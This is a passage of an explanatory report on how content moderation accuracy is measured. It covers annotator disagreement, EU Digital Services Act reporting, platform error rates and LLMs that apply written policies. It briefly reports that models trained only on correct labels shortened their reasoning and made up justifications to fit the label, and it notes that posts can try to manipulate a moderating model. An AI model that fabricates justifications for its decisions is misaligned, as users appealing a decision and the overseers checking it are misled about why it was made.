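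Always answering "50%" would give a squared difference of at most 0.25, because no share of annotators is more than 0.5 away from 0.5. All six models scored worse than that on hedonic entertainment, and two also did on intolerance. A good score on undisputed questions is therefore weak evidence that a model's probabilities reflect human disagreement. Newer models may do better, since both model families date from early 2025.

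The protocol sorts whole questions rather than individual posts, so the disputed set will include posts that everyone considered plainly intolerant. A team could instead sort the posts by how evenly annotators split. *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (2024) compares ways to measure this and favors the distance between the share who say "toxic" and 0.5. Entropy, a common alternative, barely distinguishes the most disputed posts from one another. An even split has an entropy of 1 and a distance of 0, while a six-to-four split has an entropy of 0.97 and a distance of 0.1.

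Ruiz and colleagues gave the models the same annotation guidelines as the human annotators. If the annotators were applying rules, some of their disagreement came from mistakes, and testing a model against the split in their labels rewards it for reproducing those mistakes. Suppose three in ten annotators overlook the exemption for quotations that the poster condemns. A model that correctly gives the neighbour post a 0% chance of breaking the policy would have a squared difference of 0.09, while one that gives it a 30% chance would score perfectly. Testing against the split makes sense when annotators report their own views, but for policy labels it makes sense only for posts on which the rules leave the answer open.

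### What EU law asks platforms to report

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish regular reports on their moderation. These reports must include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated moderation (Article 15(1)(e)). Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must break these indicators down by official EU language (Article 42(2)(c)).

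Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) point out in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that the Act specifies neither how to measure accuracy nor which labels to measure it against, so a platform could choose whichever measure and labels make it look best. They reject ordinary accuracy because violations are rare, and argue for precision and recall because each corresponds to a right that the law has to balance. Wrongly removing a post lowers precision and interferes with someone's freedom of expression, while missing a hateful post lowers recall and leaves its targets exposed to discrimination.

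*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) requires platforms to report the accuracy, precision and recall of each automated system in a standard template. They must also describe how they calculated the figures and, where possible, how these vary between groups such as demographic categories. For the largest platforms, the first reports in this format cover July to December 2025.

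The template specifies these figures "for automatically removed content", which is odd for recall because the posts a system misses are still up. If a platform looked only at removed posts, its recall would always be 100%, and its accuracy would equal its precision. To calculate recall, it also has to search for violations among the posts it left up.

That search can take a lot of labeling. If two posts in 1,000 break the rules, people have to label about 50,000 random posts to find 100 violations. Wei and colleagues recommend stratified sampling, which uses a classifier to group posts by how likely they are to break the rules. People then label a larger share of the groups where violations are common. If they label half the posts in a high-scoring group and 1% of those in a low-scoring group, each violation they find counts as two in the first group and 100 in the second. In simulations,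 this gave good estimates of recall with far fewer labels.

The template calls for platforms to describe how they check removals, but neither it nor the Act specifies who decides whether a removed post broke the rules. That could be the original moderator, an expert auditor, a panel of crowd workers or another AI system. The standard is presumably the law or the platform's policy rather than users' opinions, because the Act defines content moderation as dealing with illegal content and content that breaches a platform's terms.

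It also sets no minimum score. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) argues that judging moderation quality requires a declared target that doesn't come from the platform's own operational counts. Without one, a reader can learn that a system's precision is 90% but not whether the platform considers that good enough.

### What recent reports count as an error

The first standardised reports are hard to compare. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the reports of the eight largest social media platforms in the EU and found problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness in all of them. Some platforms' reports also conflicted with the information they gave in the EU's public database of individual moderation decisions. Earlier research they cite found that Facebook, Instagram and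 X had reported heavy use of fully automated moderation but described the same kind of decisions in the database as not fully automated. An error rate for "automated" decisions is hard to interpret when it isn't clear which decisions were automated.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the company's "enforcement precision", the share of removals that were correct, at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Meta also reports that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. Both figures describe the same mistakes. About one in ten removals was wrong, but Meta removed less than 1% of content, so the mistakes are a far smaller share of everything people posted. Both figures cover every kind of violation worldwide, so they don't show how accurate Meta's decisions on hate speech are.

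TikTok removed about 112 million items in the EU in the second half of 2025, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. Automated systems acted on 93.8% of the violating content without prior human review, and TikTok later confirmed 97.6% of those decisions as accurate. If these percentages apply to all 112 million items, about 2.5 million automated removals were wrong. How good the 97.6% figure is depends on how TikTok confirmed the decisions. It could have had reviewers re-check a random sample, or it could have counted every decision as accurate unless a user successfully appealed.

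The Act also lets users take disputes to independent bodies. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, hears complaints about posts that platforms removed, posts they left up and accounts they suspended, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that such bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of resolved disputes. People mostly dispute decisions they think are mistaken, so this figure is not the error rate for all platform decisions.

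A single platform could produce figures this different. Suppose its users publish 100,000 posts and it removes 1,000, including 100 by mistake. Fifty users appeal, including 30 whose posts it wrongly removed, and 25 appeals succeed.

| Way of counting errors | Working | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong removals as a share of all posts | 100 ÷ 100,000 | 0.1% |
| Successful appeals as a share of removals | 25 ÷ 1,000 | 2.5% |
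| Wrong removals as a share of removals | 100 ÷ 1,000 | 10% |
| Successful appeals as a share of appeals | 25 ÷ 50 | 50% |

None of these rates includes hateful posts that the platform failed to remove. Only the third is the complement of precision, and to measure it, the platform must have someone re-check removals that nobody appealed. As DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* points out, counts of an automated system's actions can't show its mistakes, so a person has to judge its decisions.

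The people who re-check decisions also disagree with one another. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, two people using the same detailed guidelines gave different labels to about 6% of tweets. Those tweets were unusually disputed, but an error rate of 2.4% could easily change if different reviewers did the checking. In Meta's report, for example, the measured prevalence of nudity, violent content and bullying rose in the third quarter of 2025. The company attributes the rise largely to changes in reviewers' training and procedures, which affected how they labelled the samples, so the amount of bullying on Facebook may not have changed.

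AI systems are now taking over some of the checking as well. OECD's *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* (2026) reports that Meta had replaced about half of human moderation on Facebook and Instagram with AI and was aiming for more than 90% by late 2026. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says the company is also using AI to help measure how much violating content remains. If the moderating and checking systems both overlook the exemption for condemned quotations, the platform will remove the neighbour post and record the removal as correct.

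## Whether models that read the policy settle the question

A platform can avoid much of the trouble with training labels by giving a large language model its written policy and each post, and asking whether the post breaks the rules. To drop the exemption that protects the neighbour post, the platform would only have to delete a sentence from the instructions.

Palla and colleagues at Spotify call this approach "policy-as-prompt", where a prompt is the text given to a language model. The model's answer is a kind of prescriptive label, since it comes from applying a written rule. But the platform still needs people's labels to check whether the model applies the rule as intended.

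### Fewer labels for training

If annotators occasionally misread a rule, the correct labels in a classifier's training data usually outweigh their mistakes. Palla and colleagues point out that a prompt lacks this protection, so one unclear phrase can affect the decision on every post. Builders also can't tell from reading a prompt how the model will interpret it.

The same researchers tested how much the policy's wording matters. Moderators at a music platform labelled 2,115 written requests for playlists, and the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, several versions of the policy with nearly the same meaning. The model did best when the policy had bullet points and sections, and worst when it was wordy. With two of the versions, one more concise and one with altered punctuation, it was right 78.97% and 78.90% of the time, but it gave different answers to some requests. In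 principle, two prompts that are each right 79% of the time could disagree on 42% of requests, if they never led to a mistake on the same one, and an engineer comparing only their accuracy would not see this.

Policy-conditioned models can also learn from far fewer labels. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on three moderation tasks at Meta, with the policy in the prompt. In this method, a model writes several answers to the same case, and training makes the better-rewarded answers more likely. With a few hundred labelled examples, these models often matched or beat models that had learned directly from tens of thousands. On one task, training on 61 examples that the original model had answered inconsistently worked as well as training on the full set of 677 (F1 of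 0.88 versus 0.87).

Those few hundred labels still matter a great deal because, as Liu and colleagues explain, they define the correct standard. Policy makers assign them themselves, then spend a couple of months training expert reviewers to follow that standard. A program also can't check the model's reasoning the way a compiler checks code. When the researchers rewarded only correct final labels, the models' explanations shrank from about 250 words to under 50, and the models increasingly made up justifications to fit the label.

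Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, present a model that runs on a single consumer graphics card. They trained it on contradictory examples so that it would learn to interpret policies instead of memorising one, and it was at least as accurate as much larger models in seven areas of harm. They say this turns a machine-learning task into a policy-writing task. But they also had to devise a new way to build unambiguous training datasets. The model learned from labels how to read policies in general, so a platform may not need to collect training labels for each new rule.

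### gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) covers gpt-oss-safeguard, two models that the company released in October 2025 for anyone to download. A developer supplies a policy, and the model reasons through it in writing before labelling a text.

In OpenAI's main test, models judged each text under several policies at once. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the gold labels for all of them. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model got 46.3% of texts right. The model it was built from got 32.5%, the reasoning version of GPT-5 got 43.2%, and Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI uses internally, got 52.2%.

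These scores understate how accurate the models are on each policy, because a single mistake makes the whole answer count as wrong. Suppose each text came with five policies and a model's errors were independent. A model that got all five right 46.3% of the time would be right about 86% of the time on each policy (0.857⁵ ≈ 0.463). GPT-5's score would correspond to about 85%. OpenAI doesn't report the number of policies, so the true accuracy per policy could be higher or lower.

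The results on public datasets are harder to interpret because the labels and the prompts were based on different rules. For the texts that Markov and colleagues released in 2022, OpenAI gave the models its internal policies, with one adapted to account for later changes. gpt-oss-safeguard had an F1 of 82.9% and GPT-5 had 79.8%. For ToxicChat, a set of messages to a chatbot, the models got a short prompt adapted from OpenAI's policies. GPT-5 scored 81.0% and the larger safeguard model scored 79.3%. ToxicChat's annotators hadn't worked from that prompt, so a model could follow it correctly and still get a lower score.

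OpenAI has found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests training such a classifier for more complex risks. Reading a policy for every post is also slow and expensive. When OpenAI uses Safety Reasoner, a model that reads the policy, smaller and faster classifiers first choose which content it should examine, so a violation they miss may never reach it.

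### A test on Bluesky posts

In September 2026, Majumdar and colleagues published ModerationBench, which compares policy-conditioned models with a platform's working moderation system. It has four sets of 1,000 Bluesky posts. Two of the researchers labelled every post, and a third resolved most of their disagreements. Agreement between the first two, measured by kappa, was 0.813 across all 4,000 posts.

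| Set | How the researchers chose the posts | Judged unsafe | First disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | At random from the whole platform | 2.7% | 31 |
| Moderated | From posts that Bluesky had labelled, balanced across nine categories | 83.7% | 163 |
| Near-moderated | Unlabelled posts most similar to the moderated ones | 34.6% | 120 |
| Safe | From verified organisations, such as news media | 0% | 0 |

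The models could read both text and images. With Bluesky's full policy in the prompt, the four main models all had a higher F1 score than Bluesky's own system on the random posts.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's system | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

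Compared with one-sentence definitions alone, detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts that the models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. The definition of "rude", for instance, includes crude language, while the detailed rules exempt swearing that doesn't attack anyone. Flagging such swearing is reasonable under the definition alone.

The researchers also tried replacing the detailed rules with ten examples of Bluesky's past decisions for each label. Gemini did about as well with the examples, with an F1 of 0.59, but at 2.7 times the cost. Gemma was about 6.5 times slower. Models trained specifically for safety did badly. Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 0.14 under the categories it was trained on and only 0.24 with Bluesky's policy in the prompt, while a general model from the same family reached 0.44. Training on one fixed policy can apparently make it harder for a model to follow another.

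Gemma, which can be downloaded and run privately, processed about 49 posts a minute on one high-end chip when given the full policy. Bluesky users published 1.14 billion posts between March and December 2025, or roughly 2,600 a minute, so checking them all would take more than 50 such chips running constantly. This helps explain why OpenAI first screens content with classifiers that need less compute.

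### What an F1 of 0.60 means here

The annotators labeled only about 27 of the 1,000 random posts unsafe, and Gemini found about 18 of them. By the usual formula for sampling error, its true recall could be anywhere from about 0.49 to 0.84. Gemini is still far ahead of Bluesky's system, but small differences between the models mean little.

The annotators' own disagreement is an even better reason not to treat 1.0 as the natural target. Suppose we score one annotator's first labels against the other's. If they both called *a* posts unsafe and disagreed about 31, then:

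F1 = 2*a* ÷ (2*a* + 31)

The number of posts both annotators first labelled unsafe, *a*, is at most 27 unless discussion overturned some of those shared labels. The F1 between their first labels was therefore at most 54 ÷ 85 ≈ 0.64, slightly above Gemini's 0.60. The final labels are more reliable than either annotator's first attempt, but this suggests that the best model agreed with the final labels about as well as two careful annotators first agreed with each other.

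The kappa of 0.813 does not show this because it pools four very different sets. There was no disagreement on the safe posts, and most of the moderated ones were unsafe, so much of the agreement comes from telling these two sets apart. The published counts imply that kappa was at most about 0.6 on the random posts and only about 0.4 on the moderated ones.

F1 also depends on the mix of posts. All four models scored 0.92 on the moderated set, but a program that flagged every post would score 0.91 on it, with a precision of 0.837 and a recall of 1.

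The annotators and the models also worked from slightly different rules. The annotators had Bluesky's short definitions and their own codebook. Instead of the codebook, the models got Bluesky's community guidelines and a set of detailed rules that the researchers compiled partly from the documentation for Bluesky's image classifier. Those rules count a woman in a sports bra with nothing over it as "sexual". The short definition requires sexual intent or provocation, so an annotator could reasonably label a photo of a runner in a sports bra safe, and a model that followed its instructions would then be marked wrong.

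The annotators judged about one in six of the posts that Bluesky had labelled to be safe. Majumdar and colleagues take this as a sign that Bluesky sometimes flags too much, which may be right. Bluesky could answer that its moderators understand its policy better than outsiders do, and the researchers acknowledge that no expert moderators took part. The annotators also judged each post without the surrounding conversation, which can matter for labels such as "rude".

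The scores depend heavily on whose labels are treated as correct. Gemini flagged about 33 of the random posts, while Bluesky had labelled at most six. If Bluesky's labels were the gold standard, Gemini's F1 could be no higher than 2 × 6 ÷ (33 + 6) ≈ 0.31, and Bluesky's system would score a perfect 1. The score of 0.60 is a good measure of how closely Gemini followed this team's reading of the policy, but it doesn't show whether Bluesky should adopt that reading.

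### Two models and one policy

Gemma and Qwen usually gave the moderated posts the same label. Majumdar and colleagues asked both models to quote the parts of the policy that supported each decision. When the models agreed on a label, they tended to quote the same rules (a rank correlation of 0.82). When they disagreed, the overlap was weaker (0.58). They disagreed, for example, on a vulgar insult aimed at both Christ and the reader. Gemma labelled it "intolerant" because of the hostility to Christianity, while Qwen labelled it "rude" because of the crude language. In other cases, Gemma quoted the definition of "rude", while Qwen quoted the exceptions and called the post safe.

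The models gave these quotations after choosing a label, so the quotations may be justifications rather than the real causes of the decisions. Meta has seen explanations made up to fit a label, which is a reason for caution. But both readings are often defensible, whatever led each model to its choice. When two of the researchers independently judged which model had made the better decision, their kappa was only 0.27. In cases where one model said "rude" and the other said "safe", the researchers agreed on the better decision just 40% of the time.

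Changing the model can therefore change how a platform enforces a policy, even if the text stays the same. A platform could run two models on the same posts and send the disagreements to its policy team, much as prescriptive projects use disagreements between annotators to find unclear guidelines. This won't catch misreadings that both models share, or reveal much about rules that rarely come up. Neither model ever quoted 71 of the policy's 177 rules (about 40%), so a good score on these posts is weak evidence that the models can apply those rules.

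### When the policy changes but the post doesn't

A model could score well by recognising posts that most policies forbid, while making little use of the policy in its prompt. To check, testers can keep the post and change the policy so that the correct answer changes. The neighbour post, judged with and without its exemption, would make one such pair. A model that always answers "violation" will be right half the time on these pairs but will never get both answers in a pair right. Random guessing gets both right 25% of the time.

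Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *PolicyShiftGuard* with 265 images and 28 policies. For example, a policy for medical education might allow nudity that a policy for families forbids. GPT-5.4 got both answers right for 45.5% of pairs and Gemini 3 Flash for 50.6%. The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on pairs in which the same image was allowed under one policy and forbidden under another, and it reached 72.1%. On policies unlike those in its main training, it still got both answers right more often than Gemini, but Gemini was more accurate on single decisions (78.3% against 69.9%).

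On average, people got individual decisions right 89% of the time. Song and colleagues didn't score them on pairs, but if people's errors were independent, they would get both answers in a pair right about 79% of the time (0.89²). The gap between people and the specially trained model may therefore be fairly small.

The correct answers in this benchmark are factual labels, in the sense used by Balagopalan and colleagues. Three models recorded features of each image, such as a weapon or a medical setting, and a program applied the policy's rule to the majority answers. People had an "error" rate of 11%. Some of these "errors" may be slips, and in others people may have given an image the benefit of the doubt.

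In *RuleSafe-VL*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) keep the policy fixed and change the context instead. They wrote 93 rules based on those of Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok, and collected 2,166 cases that combine an image with text. In 1,248 of the cases, the right decision depends on missing information, such as whether the audience includes children or whether a gory picture has a medical purpose.

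| Task | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether there is enough information to decide (F1) | 64.5 | 88.9 |
| Decide correctly in every context given for a case | 35.4% | 84.2% |

Giving models a structured list of the rules changed their scores on the first task by between −3.8 and +5.5 points, so a clearer policy didn't solve the problem. The researchers suspect that the strongest models decide too readily when they should ask for more information. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.4 also did badly on cases in which the text and the image each provided enough information. The experts had training and worked on only part of the benchmark, so ordinary moderators might do worse.

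Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, asked models to judge the same text by three criteria: whether it contains offensive language, whether the writer has a harmful intention, and whether it shows readers how to do harm. The question "how do I kill a person and get away with it?" has a harmful intention but gives no instructions. Llama 3.1 called it unsafe by both criteria. When these two criteria required different answers, the four models got between 6% and 53% of pairs right, depending on the model and which of the four datasets was used.

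The models also flagged too many posts for offensive language, including some that only quoted it, although the criterion excluded quotations. A platform that wants to protect posts like the neighbour's should test whether the model applies its exemption, because writing the exemption into the prompt may not be enough.

These gold labels are uncertain as well. GPT-4.1 scored each text on six features, and a program turned the scores into verdicts. When five people labelled 200 of the texts, any two of them agreed on average 70% of the time about offensive language, 71% about intention and 83% about instructions. Their majority label matched the computed one 84% of the time for intention and 98% for instructions, so a person who always sided with the majority would get both labels right roughly 82% of the time (0.84 × 0.98). The models scored so far below this that uncertainty in the gold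 labels can't explain the gap.

### Deliberation and appeals

Even a model that read every rule perfectly would not do all of a moderator's work. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that moderation is a way for a community to govern itself. Moderators discuss difficult cases, users appeal decisions, and the rules change with the community's norms. If a model applies the rules, volunteer moderators will get less practice applying them and may lose the knowledge needed to improve them. People may also start writing rules that suit the model rather than the community.

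The same paper argues that prompts can't guarantee a model's behaviour. The instructions of the company that made the model take priority over the platform's, and users can write posts that try to manipulate the model. Because a model also can't take responsibility for a decision, the researchers want models only to assist people or supplement their discussions.

The point about responsibility applies equally to ordinary classifiers, which platforms have used for years. The prediction that moderators' expertise will be lost is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it. Prompts do create a newer problem, which Palla and colleagues also raise. After a bad decision, it can be hard to tell whether the fault lay in the policy's wording, the model's interpretation of it, or both. The policy's author, the engineer who wrote the prompt and the company that made the model can each blame the others.

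People who build these systems had mostly made their case before that paper appeared, so they weren't replying to it. Palla and colleagues don't think a prompt alone is enough. They recommend recording every change to it with the reason, testing how small wording changes affect decisions, and keeping a library of difficult cases. Chakrabarti and colleagues are more optimistic and see new ways to govern platforms. A volunteer community that can't afford to train a classifier might write its own rules and run a free model to apply them. Models that write out their reasoning could also give users something specific to appeal against, although OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can include invented content that doesn't reflect the policy.

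Other builders have taken the policy out of the prompt. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu that compares each new post with a library of 40,000 labelled cases. It finds the 16 most similar cases and labels the post by a vote among those that are similar enough. If none are, a person reviews the post. When the policy changes, staff update the labels in the library without retraining any model. In the company's test set of 50,000 posts about conflict between men and women, one policy revision changed the correct label of 10,000. The system makes it easy to put new labels into effect, but people still have to work out what those labels should be.

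An appeal shows why a platform would need both a policy-conditioned model and people's labels. Suppose a model removes the neighbour post, the post's writer appeals, and a panel decides that the exemption should have protected it. The platform can add a clarification to the prompt that day, but the new wording could change decisions on other posts. Before using the new prompt, the platform should test it on posts whose correct labels people have already settled, including some that quote an insult and agree with it.
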